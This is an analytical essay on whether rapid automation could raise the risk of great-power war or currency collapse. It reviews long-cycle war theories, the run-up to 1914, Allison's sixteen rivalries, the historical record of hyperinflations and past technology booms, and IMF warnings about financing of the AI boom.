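The political scientists George Modelski and William Thompson, in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), proposed that economic and political power rise and fall together in long cycles. Rasler and Thompson, in *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*, attribute these cycles to major innovations, which come in clusters and appear in one economy before they spread. They argue that as long as no other country can match that economy's new industries, the industries earn enough to pay for a navy that can operate around the world. When other countries copy the innovations, the leader's advantage shrinks, and a "global war" over who will lead becomes more likely. Victory helps bring about a second burst of innovation. In Britain, cotton and iron came before the wars against Napoleon, and railways and steam came after them. In the United States,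 steel, chemicals and electrical goods came first, followed by aircraft, cars and electronics after 1945.

Rasler and Thompson measure leadership by naval strength, counting armed sailing ships at the start of their series in 1494 and aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines by the end. They call a state a world power if it has at least half of the total, and only Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States have qualified. They identify five global wars since 1494, treating the two world wars as one. The challenger lost every time, and twice the leadership passed to the old leader's ally, from the Dutch to Britain and from Britain to the United States. These wars were most likely when the leading navy's share was falling while a land power was growing stronger in Europe.

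This theory implies that war would be less likely while one country was far ahead in automation, and that the danger would grow as others caught up. The preventive-war argument is nearly the opposite, since it places the danger at the point when one country pulls ahead. Both could be right, with one dangerous period when the lead opens and another when it closes. RAND's warning about a state defending its monopoly on AGI fits the second period.

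Five wars are very little evidence for such a large theory. New leaders also emerge from global wars by definition, because Rasler and Thompson count a conflict as a global war only if it leads to a new concentration of power. Their statistical tests of how innovation leads to naval power and war use only British and American data from the 19th and 20th centuries. If the pattern continued, the next period of intense conflict would come in about 2030 to 2050, possibly involving China. But they accept that nuclear weapons may have made a global war too irrational to fight, or that a single economy may no longer be able to dominate innovation.

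### Goldstein's long waves

The international relations scholar Joshua Goldstein studied the severity of wars, rather than which country leads, in *A War-Economy Theory of the Long Wave*. He divides the years from 1495 to 1975 into ten cycles, each with a peak in deaths from wars between great powers. The eight complete cycles lasted between 28 and 65 years. He argues that prosperity gives governments the money for bigger wars, which drain the economy until it recovers and the cycle repeats.

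To test this, Goldstein used data from about 1750 to 1935 on war deaths, industrial production, prices and wages. He checked whether the past twelve years of each series helped predict the others. Higher production tended to precede more severe wars, and severe wars tended to precede lower production. The link disappeared when he looked back only five years, as his theory predicts, because war chests take time to fill. War also raised prices, which supports the view that a great-power war would be bad for currencies.

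Two of his results make the theory hard to apply to automation. When he added a list of innovations, he found no significant connection between them and war or production, though he suspects the data may be poor. The Second World War also came too soon after the First to fit the cycle, so he left it out of the test. He attributes the mismatch to the enormous resources the United States brought into the conflict. That may be correct, but leaving out the deadliest war weakens a theory of severe wars. If the link between production and severity holds, very fast automated growth could pay for a far larger war than any before it without making war more likely.

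*The Predictive Power of Long Wave Theory, 1989-2004* reviews Goldstein's forecast, based on the cycle, that the 1990s would be peaceful and prosperous, which held up well. It also identifies 2015 to 2030 as the next dangerous phase, with war possibly peaking in the late 2020s. One successful forecast is weak evidence for the method, especially since he checked it only against American data and used military spending as a proxy for war deaths.

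In *When is a Wave a Wave?* (2005), the economist Gerald Silverberg tested whether these cycles exist. He used spectral analysis, which breaks a data series into waves of different lengths and measures how much each contributes. A real cycle would show up as a peak at its own length. Silverberg found no peak at 50 years in Goldstein's war data, and none at about 110 years in Modelski and Thompson's naval data. He also pointed out that in data of this kind, the largest wave always appears to be about half as long as the record. Researchers with 100 to 150 years of economic statistics would therefore tend to find a cycle of 50 to 60 years even if none existed.

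Goldstein argues in defence that cycles needn't have a fixed length. Silverberg replies that almost any random process would then count as a cycle. He is right about forecasting, since nobody can predict when a war will come from a cycle of unknown length. He did find that deaths in great-power wars are much more clustered than chance would produce, but nobody can use that to date the next severe war.

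### Whether rivalry speeds up technology

All these theories treat technology mainly as a cause of rivalry, but rivalry can also speed up the adoption of technology. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad examined how quickly almost 160 countries adopted twenty technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, between 1820 and 2008. Adoption was faster when military and industrial strength was spread more evenly among states. A one-standard-deviation fall in the concentration of power raised the average adoption rate from 4.3 to 5.6 percent a year.

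The proposed explanation is a model in which a government has to choose between pleasing firms that would lose from a new technology and keeping up with foreign rivals. When power is evenly spread among countries, the government is more likely to face a serious challenge from abroad, so it gives in to those firms less often. Sweden's parliament, for example, had refused to fund railways for more than 25 years. It agreed to fund them after the Crimean War began in 1853, and by the early 1870s railways took almost 15 percent of government revenue.

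Changes in the balance of power came before changes in the speed of adoption, not the other way round. This order does not prove that one caused the other, and the measure of power includes steel and energy use, which depend on technology. But the result held when Milner and Solstad removed those two items. If they are right, periods of rapid technical change may look dangerous partly because tense rivalries encourage governments to adopt technology faster.

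Competition between the United States and China could therefore speed up automation in both countries, as governments overrule the unions and local voters who oppose it. Milner and Solstad warn that their theory may not fit the most advanced technologies, such as chipmaking machines, because leading states have more reason to keep those to themselves. American chip controls are an example.

### Britain's lead and the peace after 1815

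The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain made about a tenth of the world's manufactured goods in 1830 and almost a quarter in 1880. Europe had no general war between 1815 and 1914. Long-cycle theorists credit this partly to British leadership, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the great powers fought several smaller wars between 1853 and 1871, when Britain's industrial lead was close to its peak.

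The other powers had little reason to attack Britain before it grew stronger. Its economy grew by only about 2 percent a year, and its large navy and small army meant it could blockade France or Russia but not occupy them. Its rivals could also buy British machines and copy them. Britain used its industrial lead much less peacefully outside Europe. British steamships helped defeat China in the First Opium War (1839–1842), and cheap victories like this helped build the empires that later became too expensive to hold. A country that automated first might similarly stay at peace with other great powers while threatening much weaker states.

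### Germany's fear of Russia in 1914

By 1913 Germany made more than twice as much steel as Britain. If Germany wanted economic leadership, it had good reason to wait. The industrialist Hugo Stinnes said in 1911 that three or four more years of peace would make Germany the economic master of Europe.

German generals were more worried about Russia, which had more than twice Germany's population and was industrialising quickly. A Russian programme approved in 1914 would add nearly half a million men to the army by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would carry troops to the German border faster. Germany's war plan relied on defeating France in about six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise, so faster Russian mobilisation threatened the plan. According to a later account by the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told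 him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years, and wanted a preventive war while Germany could still win.

This closely resembles the model of preventive war. If Moltke thought that Germany's odds of winning would drop from 60 to 40 percent in three years, he expected a decline of almost 7 percentage points a year, more than the roughly 5.5 that the declining state tolerates in the earlier example. The example assumes a war with fairly small losses, which some German leaders expected but did not get.

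Historians have argued for over a century about how much this fear mattered. Fritz Fischer held that German leaders deliberately risked a European war to make Germany a world power. Others spread the blame among several governments, including Austria-Hungary, which wanted to crush Serbia, and Russia, which was the first great power to order general mobilisation. The strongest evidence against a simple preventive motive is that Germany didn't attack in 1905, when its chances were far better because Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. Moltke called for war "the sooner the better" in December 1912, but war didn't come for another year and a half. In late July 1914 the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, belatedly urged Austria-Hungary to accept mediation.

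Fear of Russia probably made German leaders more willing to gamble once the assassination of the Austrian heir had started a crisis, but it's doubtful that this fear would have caused the war without a crisis. Moltke was alarmed that Russia, a large, poorer country, was making wider use of railways, a technology that was already decades old. This fits Ding's argument about the spread of technology.

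### Two declines without war

The United States overtook Britain in manufacturing in the 1890s. In 1895 President Cleveland demanded that Britain accept arbitration of a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana, and hinted at war. Britain agreed. It then gave up its treaty right to share control of a canal across Central America, lost most of a dispute over the Alaskan border, and reduced its fleet in American waters.

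British leaders knew that American power was growing. In 1902 the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, reflected that Britain could have kept it manageable by intervening in the Civil War of the 1860s, and that such a chance doesn't come twice. But the United States was an ocean away, had a small army and showed no interest in conquering Britain. Germany was much closer and was building a battle fleet, and without that threat Britain might have conceded less to the United States. Rasler and Thompson add that leading powers in decline are less likely to fight a challenger that resembles them in politics, culture and reliance on sea trade. All of these conditions were present in the American case, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

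The Soviet Union's decline is a closer comparison with the present, because both sides had nuclear weapons and a lag in computing was part of the Soviet problem. Soviet economic growth slowed from the 1970s. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff until 1984, warned that the country was falling behind in electronics and the precision weapons that depended on them. Mikhail Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989 rather than go to war before the gap widened, and the Soviet Union broke up two years later.

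Tens of thousands of nuclear warheads allowed Soviet leaders to give up territory without fearing an invasion, and made attacking the United States suicidal. Gorbachev's personality mattered too, since a harder leader might have used force to keep Eastern Europe. The Soviet decline was still dangerous. In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence officers searched for signs of a surprise American nuclear attack, and a NATO exercise in November 1983 alarmed some of them, though historians disagree about how close it came to causing a war.

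China's rise is a second case from the nuclear age, and it is still unfolding. China overtook the United States in manufacturing output around 2010, and the two countries have since become more hostile but have not fought.

### Allison's sixteen rivalries

The best-known count of such cases comes from the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. He calls the danger "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen cases since the late 15th century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war.

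Sixteen cases are too few to establish a precise rate. Even if they were a random sample, 12 wars out of 16 would be compatible with a true rate between about 48 and 93 percent. The cases also vary widely in length. The wars between the Habsburgs and the Ottoman Empire began in 1526 and ended in 1699, and two neighbouring empires would probably have fought in that time whether or not one was rising. To know whether power shifts made war more likely, Allison would have to compare these pairs with rivals whose relative power stayed the same.

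Critics object to how Graham Allison's team chose and coded its cases of rising powers challenging ruling ones. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* says the list is meant to include every case, not a sample, and counts as war any conflict with at least 1,000 deaths a year. It also says there is no agreed measure of national power, so the team relied on historians' judgments and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle differences. A New York University group that re-examined the project objects that the team never formally defined "rising" and "ruling", and argues that the quality of relations between two states would be a better outcome to study than war alone. Hanania argues in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* that the list suffers from selection bias and leaves out other causes of war.

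The early cases also have little to do with industry. The Habsburgs rose in 1519 because Charles of Spain won an imperial election, and the Ottomans doubled their tax base by conquering Egypt and Syria. The rising side sometimes attacked first, contrary to what the preventive-war argument implies. France was the declining power when it attacked the Habsburgs, but Sweden was rising when it invaded Germany in 1630. The list also includes Japan's attack in 1941, although Japan is counted as the rising power and its leaders acted because they expected to become weaker.

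Only two of the sixteen cases, the Cold War and Germany's growing influence in Europe since the 1990s, began after 1945, and neither led to war. Two cases are too few to show that nuclear weapons or anything else has ended the danger, but they make the overall rate of 75 percent a poor estimate of the risk of war between the United States and China.

### The base rate and published forecasts

A forecaster could instead start from how often great powers have fought. *Great power conflict*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts about two great-power wars a century over the past 500 years. That implies a risk of 2 percent a year, or about 80 percent over 80 years. The count depends on how such a war is defined. Goldstein's *Data Analysis 3* uses a list by the political scientist Jack Levy of 64 wars between great powers from 1495 to 1975, or about 13 a century. Most of them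 were much smaller than a world war.

Great powers have not fought each other for about 80 years, or for just over 70 if the fighting between American and Chinese troops in Korea counts. 80,000 Hours lists the usual explanations: nuclear deterrence, the spread of democracy, growth and trade, and international institutions. But if the risk of such a war were 2 percent a year, there would be a 20 percent chance of going 80 years without one by luck. The statistician Aaron Clauset, interviewed in Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, accepts that democracy, alliances and trade seem to reduce the risk of war but considers the statistical case for a lasting peace weak. In a 2018 study of wars since 1823, he estimated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statistics alone could confirm a change.

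Clauset's result leaves the change unproven but does not rule it out. Suppose someone in 1945 thought the yearly risk of a great-power war was equally likely to be 2 percent or 0.5 percent. After 80 years without one, they should put the chance of the lower figure at about 77 percent. They would then estimate the risk of such a war between now and 2050 at about 17 percent, compared with 38 percent if they were sure of the higher figure.

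Published forecasts are in a similar range or somewhat higher. The author of the 80,000 Hours article puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. The article also collects these forecasts from the first half of 2023, most of them from the forecasting site Metaculus:

| Event | Forecast |
|---|---|
| War between two of the ten largest military spenders | Even odds by 2048 |
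| World war with over 10 million deaths before 2050 | 20% |
| War between the United States and China before 2035 | 17% |
| War between the United States and Russia, with at least 1,000 battle deaths, before 2050 | 20% |
| War between China and India before 2035 | 19% |

The even odds by 2048 partly reflect a loose definition, since two states could count as at war if the media described them that way. All the forecasts predate the AI progress of the past three years. They don't separate out the risk from automation, so they can serve as a starting point for an estimate but not as evidence that automation raises the risk.

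### What separated the peaceful shifts from the violent ones

The declining states that stayed at peace could expect to survive their decline. Britain was separated from the United States by an ocean, and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. Germany in 1914 shared a land border with Russia and had no comparable protection. Nuclear weapons protect the United States and China as they protected the Cold War rivals, as long as automation doesn't make those weapons vulnerable. A country would be closer to Germany's position if it had no nuclear weapons or nuclear ally and its neighbour was automating much faster.

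The British case is less reassuring about a fast shift, because American industry took decades to overtake Britain's and British governments could make one concession at a time. Moltke believed Germany had only two or three years. Industrial growth as fast as Binder describes could put a government under similar pressure, particularly if it expected to be too late to act after a certain date, such as the opening of a rival's robot factories. The 1905 case suggests that even a favourable moment often passes without an attack, so an attack would probably come only after a crisis over something else.

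Britain also had a more dangerous rival than the United States, and it could settle its quarrels with the Americans by conceding a canal and some distant borders without endangering itself. Today the United States and China are each other's main rivals, they differ much more in their politics than Britain and the United States did, and neither government thinks it can safely concede Taiwan. If a crisis over Taiwan came when one side believed that automation was about to leave it permanently weaker, it would resemble July 1914 more than any of the peaceful cases, except that both governments would know that the other could destroy their cities.

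## What has destroyed currencies, and whether an AI investment bust could

Currencies have collapsed far more often than one great power has overtaken another, so history is a better guide to the risk of currency collapse than to the risk of war. Most of the worst collapses followed a war or the breakdown of a state. Busts after investment booms in new technology have usually hurt shareholders, banks and workers without destroying the currency, though currencies did collapse in some countries that had borrowed abroad.

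### The record of hyperinflation

*World Hyperinflations* (Hanke and Krus, 2012) lists 56 episodes of hyperinflation and measures inflation the same way for each. By January 2019 the list had grown to 58, according to Conversable Economist's *58 Episodes of Hyperinflation* (2019). *On Measuring Hyperinflation* (Hanke and Bushnell, 2017) adds an episode only if inflation stayed above 50 percent a month for at least 30 days and the records are good enough for others to repeat the calculation.

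All but one of these episodes began after 1900. The exception is revolutionary France in 1795. The rest fall into a few groups, whose sizes are approximate:

| Where and when | Share of the list | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Central Europe and Soviet Russia in the 1920s; Greece, Hungary, China and others in the 1940s | About a quarter | World war, civil war or occupation |
| Communist and formerly communist states, 1989 to 1997 | About half | States breaking up, output collapsing, the end of price controls and, in several cases, war |
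| Latin America, 1973 to 1991 | About an eighth | Large deficits and often foreign debt, mostly without a war |
| Africa since 1991, including Angola, Zaire and Zimbabwe | About a tenth | Civil war, or the collapse of farming and tax revenue |

None of these countries was rich, at peace and still able to collect its taxes. The Latin American cases show that a currency can collapse without a war. In Bolivia, tax revenue fell from about 9 percent of GDP in 1981 to little more than 1 percent in early 1985. The government still owed interest on its foreign debt, so it printed money to cover the shortfall.

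Peter Bernholz, an economist who studied 29 hyperinflations, concluded that governments can't keep running deficits of 40 percent or more of their spending without very high inflation. The United States now borrows about a quarter of what it spends. Its borrowing passed 40 percent of spending in 2009 and again in 2020 without a collapse of the dollar, because lenders expected those deficits to shrink.

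### Germany from 1921 to 1923

Germany's trouble began with how it paid for the First World War. According to Financial History (2022), the war cost 165 billion marks, and wartime taxes covered only about 10 percent. The government borrowed most of the rest, expecting to win and make its enemies pay. But Germany lost, and in May 1921 the victors demanded reparations of 132 billion gold marks. Germany owed this sum in gold, so it couldn't reduce the debt by printing paper marks.

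The mark's collapse accelerated. A dollar cost 4.2 marks in 1914, about 65 in January 1921 and about 190 a year later. In June 1922 nationalists murdered the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, and by January 1923 a dollar cost about 18,000 marks. Germany had fallen behind on reparations, so that month French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, which produced most of Germany's coal. The German government paid the region's workers to strike, so its spending rose just as it lost the Ruhr's output and taxes.

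Inflation also destroyed the tax revenue that might have stopped it. If prices double every month and people pay their taxes two months late, the money buys only a quarter of what it would have bought on time. By October 1923, when prices were doubling every four days, taxes covered almost none of the government's spending.

The inflation stopped within days in November 1923. The government introduced a new currency, the Rentenmark, worth a trillion old marks, and strictly limited how many it would issue. The central bank stopped lending to the government. The government dismissed about a quarter of its employees and began to collect taxes that kept their value.

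The economist Thomas Sargent found the same pattern in Austria, Hungary and Poland. In each country, prices stabilised abruptly once the government had credibly committed to balancing its budget and the central bank could refuse to finance the government. The money supply kept growing quickly for months afterwards, but this didn't cause inflation because people were willing to hold money again. Sargent concluded that expectations about future budgets mattered more than the quantity of money at any given time.

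The four cases are weaker evidence than they appear. Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* quotes Marshall Steinbaum's objection that they were really one inflation, since the same war and peace settlement affected all four countries. *Hyperinflation after the First World War in Central Europe* emphasises the recession and unemployment that followed stabilisation, and points out that Czechoslovakia stabilised its currency without hyperinflation first.

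Debt alone doesn't explain which currencies collapsed. Lopez and Mitchener (2018), in *Uncertainty and Hyperinflation*, observe that many European countries had large deficits, heavy debts and high inflation after the First World War. They argue that Germany, Austria, Poland and Hungary went on to hyperinflation because frequent shocks left people unsure what their governments would do. France avoided hyperinflation. Its prices had roughly doubled during the war, and according to *Hyperinflation and Stabilisation in Poland* (2024), it struggled against inflation until it could return to the gold standard with the franc at a lower value. Britain had created much less money and returned with the pound at its old value, which led to a deep recession.

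### Venezuela's collapse without a war

Oil brought in almost all of Venezuela's export earnings, and the government depended on that money. The price of oil fell from about 100 dollars a barrel in mid-2014 to less than 30 in early 2016. Production then fell too, because the state oil company had neglected its wells and lost many of its engineers. Price controls and the seizure of private firms had already damaged the rest of the economy. The central bank printed money to cover the government's deficit, and the government began to default on its foreign debt in late 2017. American sanctions made it harder to borrow and later to sell oil, but hyperinflation had begun before the main oil sanctions of 2019.

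In January 2019 prices in Venezuela were rising about 120,000 percent a year. Conversable Economist ranks this hyperinflation only 23rd in severity, but by then it had lasted 27 months, longer than all but four others. It ended around the start of 2022, after the government cut its spending and let people use dollars.

Venezuela's oil reserves are among the largest in the world, but it lost the ability to turn them into income. A state that relied on a few AI companies or mineral exporters for revenue could face a similar problem if demand moved elsewhere, especially if it had let the rest of its tax system decay.

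### What war does to output and prices

*The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimates of what an ordinary war does to an economy. It combines economic data for 60 countries from 1870 to 2023 with 694 cases in which a war began on a country's soil. For each case, it compares the economy's path after the war began with its earlier trend.

In a war of average intensity, with casualties equal to 2 percent of the pre-war population, output in the country where the fighting takes place falls by almost 10 percent within about four years. A full recovery takes about 12 years. Prices rise to about 20 percent above trend after six years. A country that fights only on other people's territory loses no output on average, probably because military spending makes up for lost trade. A country that stays out of the war but used to import goods worth 3 percent of its GDP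 from the war zone loses about 2 percent of its output.

*The price of war*, an earlier version by Federle, Meier and colleagues, reported that output fell by 30 percent. That figure is for large wars between states, so it is the better guide to a war between the United States and China if they fought on their own territory without nuclear weapons.

A price rise of 20 percent over six years means about 3 percentage points of extra inflation a year, far from a currency collapse. Even if war had caused every hyperinflation on the list, there would be only about one for every twelve of the 694 cases. Losing a war puts a country's currency in much more danger. Federle and colleagues find that losers suffer larger falls in output and larger price rises, and Germany and Hungary had both lost wars before their hyperinflations of 1923 and 1946.

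Anything that raises the risk of war therefore also raises the risk of currency collapse, but by much less. Suppose a country has a 10 percent chance of a major war in the next decade, and its currency has a 20 percent chance of collapsing if there is a war and a 1 percent chance if there isn't. The total risk of collapse is then 2.9 percent. If automation raises the risk of war to 15 percent, the risk of collapse rises to about 3.9 percent, even if automation doesn't affect public finances.

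The link from economic trouble to war looks weaker than the reverse. Federle and colleagues find that growth and inflation over the previous four years don't help to predict wars between states, though slow growth does help to predict civil wars and other conflicts. By their reading of the historical record, a short-term economic problem was an important motive in only six interstate wars, including the Falklands War. So a recession caused by an AI bust would be unlikely to make China and the United States fight. They caution, however, that these tests use past growth, whereas a government may go to war because of the growth it expects, which is what the preventive-war argument is about.

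### How earlier technology booms ended

Investors have borrowed and spent heavily on new technologies several times since the 1840s.

| Boom | Banks, shares and jobs | Currency |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Railway shares fell by about two-thirds between 1845 and 1850; banks and merchants failed in 1847 | The pound stayed convertible into gold |
| American railways, 1873 | Many railways defaulted; the stock exchange closed for ten days; a long slump followed | The dollar gained value, and wholesale prices roughly halved by 1896 |
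| Argentine railways and land, 1890 | Banks failed; the government stopped paying many of its debts | The paper peso lost more than half its gold value between 1887 and 1891 |
| American cars, radio and electricity, 1929 | Leading shares fell 89 percent; thousands of banks failed; unemployment reached about 25 percent | Prices fell by about a quarter; the government cut the dollar's value in gold by 41 percent in 1933 and 1934 |
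| The internet, 2000 | The Nasdaq index fell 78 percent; unemployment rose from about 4 to 6 percent | Inflation stayed low and the dollar later fell moderately |

Argentina is the only one of the five where the currency collapsed. It had borrowed from British investors to build railways and had to repay them in gold or pounds, but its government collected much of its revenue in paper pesos. This led to a sudden stop like those that threaten some exporting countries today. The crisis nearly bankrupted Barings, the London bank that had sold much of the debt, but the pound was never in serious danger.

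The crash of 1873 also hurt borrowers outside the railway industry. European investors became more cautious, so the Ottoman Empire could no longer borrow to pay its old debts and defaulted in 1875. It then printed paper money to help pay for a war with Russia, and by the end of 1879 that money had lost most of its value.

The gold standard explains part of the difference between these booms and the present. A central bank that had promised to exchange its notes for gold couldn't create money freely to save banks. In October 1847 the British government stopped a panic by allowing the Bank of England to exceed its legal limit on notes, but such exceptions had to be brief. In October 1931, with the United States deep in depression, the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from 1.5 to 3.5 percent to stop gold from leaving the country. This protected the dollar but hurt banks and employment.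 Countries that left gold early generally recovered sooner.

With no gold to protect after the internet crash, the Federal Reserve cut its rate from 6.5 percent to 1.75 percent during 2001. A central bank today can therefore prevent much of the kind of unemployment that followed the 1929 crash, but the same freedom lets it cause inflation. Protecting a currency no matter what happens to employment isn't necessarily safer, however. *Financial History* notes that the Nazis were still a small regional party during Germany's hyperinflation, and the Depression later helped them into power.

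### Perez's theory of booms and busts

The economist Carlota Perez argues in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that such crashes are a normal part of how economies absorb a new technology. She identifies five revolutions since the 1770s: early factories, steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and mass production, and information technology. During the first two or three decades of each, investors put too much money into the new industries, and share prices rise higher than profits justify. Investors lose money in the crash that follows, but the railways or cables remain, and new regulations help spread the benefits during a longer, calmer period of growth.

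On this view, an AI bust would delay automated production without preventing it. Some telecoms companies that laid fibre-optic cables in the 1990s went bankrupt, for example, but their cables later carried cheap internet traffic. AI chips would be less useful after a bust than the cables were, because they become outdated within a few years, though the power stations and buildings would last longer.

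Critics object that Perez has only five cases and can adjust the dates to fit. Under her theory, the crash of 2000 should have led to a golden age, but the financial crisis of 2008 came first, and she then treated the two as parts of one turning point. Gerald Silverberg's finding that long cycles can appear in random data also counts against the theory. Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch studied dozens of major inventions and found that many spread without a speculative bubble. The theory also gives no clear forecast for AI, since Perez regards AI as a later part of the information revolution, while others call it the start of a sixth revolution. The theory is most useful as a reminder that a technology can succeed while most of its early investors lose money.

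### How large the AI boom is

On November 16, 2026, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, said that the world economy was "standing on one leg, on the AI leg", and that a wobble could threaten financial stability (Wilkins 2026, *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy*, quoting CNBC). She was worried mainly about circular financing, in which AI companies invest in their own customers. For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which then spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. This raises the chipmaker's sales, but if the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

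The IMF puts this financing at just over 1 trillion dollars, about two-thirds of it debt, according to *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, IMF, 2026) gives a similar split for 14 deals since 2023, which involved about 300 billion dollars in shares and 650 billion in debt in exchange for promises of 1.4 trillion in future revenue.

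Total investment is much larger. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than 10 trillion dollars on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, an average of about 3.6 percent of GDP a year (*全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局*, 2026, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying The Wall Street Journal). At first the big technology companies paid for most of their share from profits. Georgieva (2026) writes in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that the companies running the largest data centres now account for 10 percent of new bonds from financially strong borrowers, up from less than 1 percent two years ago.

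Economists disagree about whether AI investment is a bubble. Krugman (2026), *bubbel trubbel*, is a conversation between the Nobel laureate Paul Krugman and two former White House economists, Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman. Bernstein calls it "probably a bubble" because planned spending exceeds plausible earnings. Furman observes that large profits are hard to defend because customers can switch easily between AI systems, but he also recalls calling Tesla a bubble in 2017, before its shares rose by about 2,000 percent.

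Furman's point about switching means AI shares could crash even if AI worked very well. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warned in April that strong competition could lower expected profits, reduce investment and set off a crash even if AI delivered the expected productivity gains. Cheap AI would then keep spreading through the economy while the companies that make it went bankrupt.

### From falling AI shares to a currency crisis

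The IMF has modelled a bust in which AI disappoints, investment falls, shares crash and the dollar weakens. 凤凰网 reports that world growth in 2028 would be up to 1.3 percentage points lower. A later 凤凰网 article, *IMF总裁警告：AI这条腿一旦打晃，全球金融都要遭殃* (2026), describes a 20 percent fall in American shares and world output 1.1 percent below the baseline by 2028. Either would be a serious setback, but only about a tenth as large as the economic loss an average war causes in the country where it takes place.

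For such a bust to destroy the dollar, several things would have to go wrong in sequence.

First, spending would fall. If AI investment worth 3.6 percent of GDP halved, the direct loss would be 1.8 percent of GDP, though part of it would fall abroad because many of the chips are imported. If households also lost 10 trillion dollars on shares and cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, demand would fall by almost another 1 percent of GDP, and the combined drop would be enough for a recession.

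In a bust, companies default and lenders lose money. If half of the $650 billion of debt in the circular deals became worthless, lenders would lose $325 billion. American banks have more than $2 trillion of their own capital, and they hold only part of this debt. Losses at insurers and lightly regulated funds are harder to trace, so a banking crisis is possible, especially if companies outside these deals default too.

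The recession and any rescues would increase public debt. Between 2007 and 2010, American federal debt rose by about 25 percent of GDP. A similar increase from today's 101 percent would bring it to about 126 percent.

Next, lenders would have to refuse to finance the government at an affordable rate. In the United States they probably wouldn't, because frightened investors usually buy American government bonds. After mid-2008 the government's borrowing costs fell and the dollar rose, although the crisis had begun in American housing. Foreign investors, who own nearly a fifth of American shares, would also bear part of the losses from an AI crash. But frightened investors don't always buy American bonds. In April 2025, after President Trump announced large tariffs, American shares, government bonds and the dollar all fell together for several days.

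Even if lenders lost confidence, the dollar would collapse only if the Federal Reserve printed so much money for so long that people stopped wanting dollars. During a slump, it can usually create a lot of money without causing much inflation. It bought about $3.5 trillion of bonds between 2008 and 2014, and inflation mostly stayed near or below 2 percent. The huge support programmes of 2020 and 2021 contributed to inflation, which peaked at about 9 percent, but the Federal Reserve raised interest rates and brought it down.

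Krugman is more worried about a liquidity trap than a currency collapse. A liquidity trap is a slump in which interest rates are already near zero, so the central bank can't revive spending by cutting them. *The Crisis Next Time* (Krugman 2026) lists it as one of three ways the American economy could get into serious trouble, along with a debt crisis and high inflation that forces up interest rates. He considers a liquidity trap a particular danger if the AI boom collapses. It would cause unemployment and perhaps falling prices, the opposite of what happens in a currency collapse.

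The three could combine. Inflation is already high, so the Federal Reserve might hesitate to cut rates in a bust. The trouble could also begin with government debt. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that higher bond yields would reduce the value of AI shares, because investors pay less for distant profits when safe bonds pay more. The government would then face higher interest costs and a recession at the same time. The currency would still collapse only if the government refused for years to raise taxes or cut spending, and forced the central bank to cover the gap.

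Markets have so far absorbed large losses. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost more than 1 trillion dollars of market value in a month in autumn 2026, but 凤凰网 reports that IMF chief Georgieva considered the recent movements orderly. On November 19 she said the IMF saw no major correction yet but expected "perhaps a little bit more" (EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise* (2026)).

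### Where the chain might not break

An AI bust would immediately reduce export income for countries that sell AI hardware. South Korea's exports were more than 80 percent higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, so they could fall sharply. In 1997 foreign banks refused to renew their short-term loans to Korea, and the won lost about half its value against the dollar within months. Korea now has more than 400 billion dollars in reserves, so an AI bust would more likely weaken the won and raise unemployment than make the currency collapse.

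The danger is greater for countries that have little to do with AI but have dollar debts and small reserves. Many have gained nothing from the boom. Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* that 32 countries now account for 95 percent of global growth, compared with 54 in April. If investors who lost money on AI pulled out of risky loans everywhere, these countries might be unable to refinance their debts. Sri Lanka ran out of dollars in 2022 after losing tourism revenue and cutting taxes. Its rupee lost almost half its value, and inflation reached about 70 percent. A weaker dollar, as in the IMF's scenario, would make dollar debts easier to repay, but a rise like the one in 2008 would make them harder to repay.

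An AI bust would most endanger the currency of a state that was also at war or had lost control of its taxes, since most hyperinflations have happened in such states. A bust mainly reduces demand, which holds prices down and gives the central bank room to help. A war over Taiwan would also bring down AI shares, but it would cut off chips and other goods while governments spent more on their armed forces. Central banks would then have to choose between rescuing borrowers and controlling prices. The pound and the dollar survived both world wars, though with heavy taxes, price controls and a lot of inflation.
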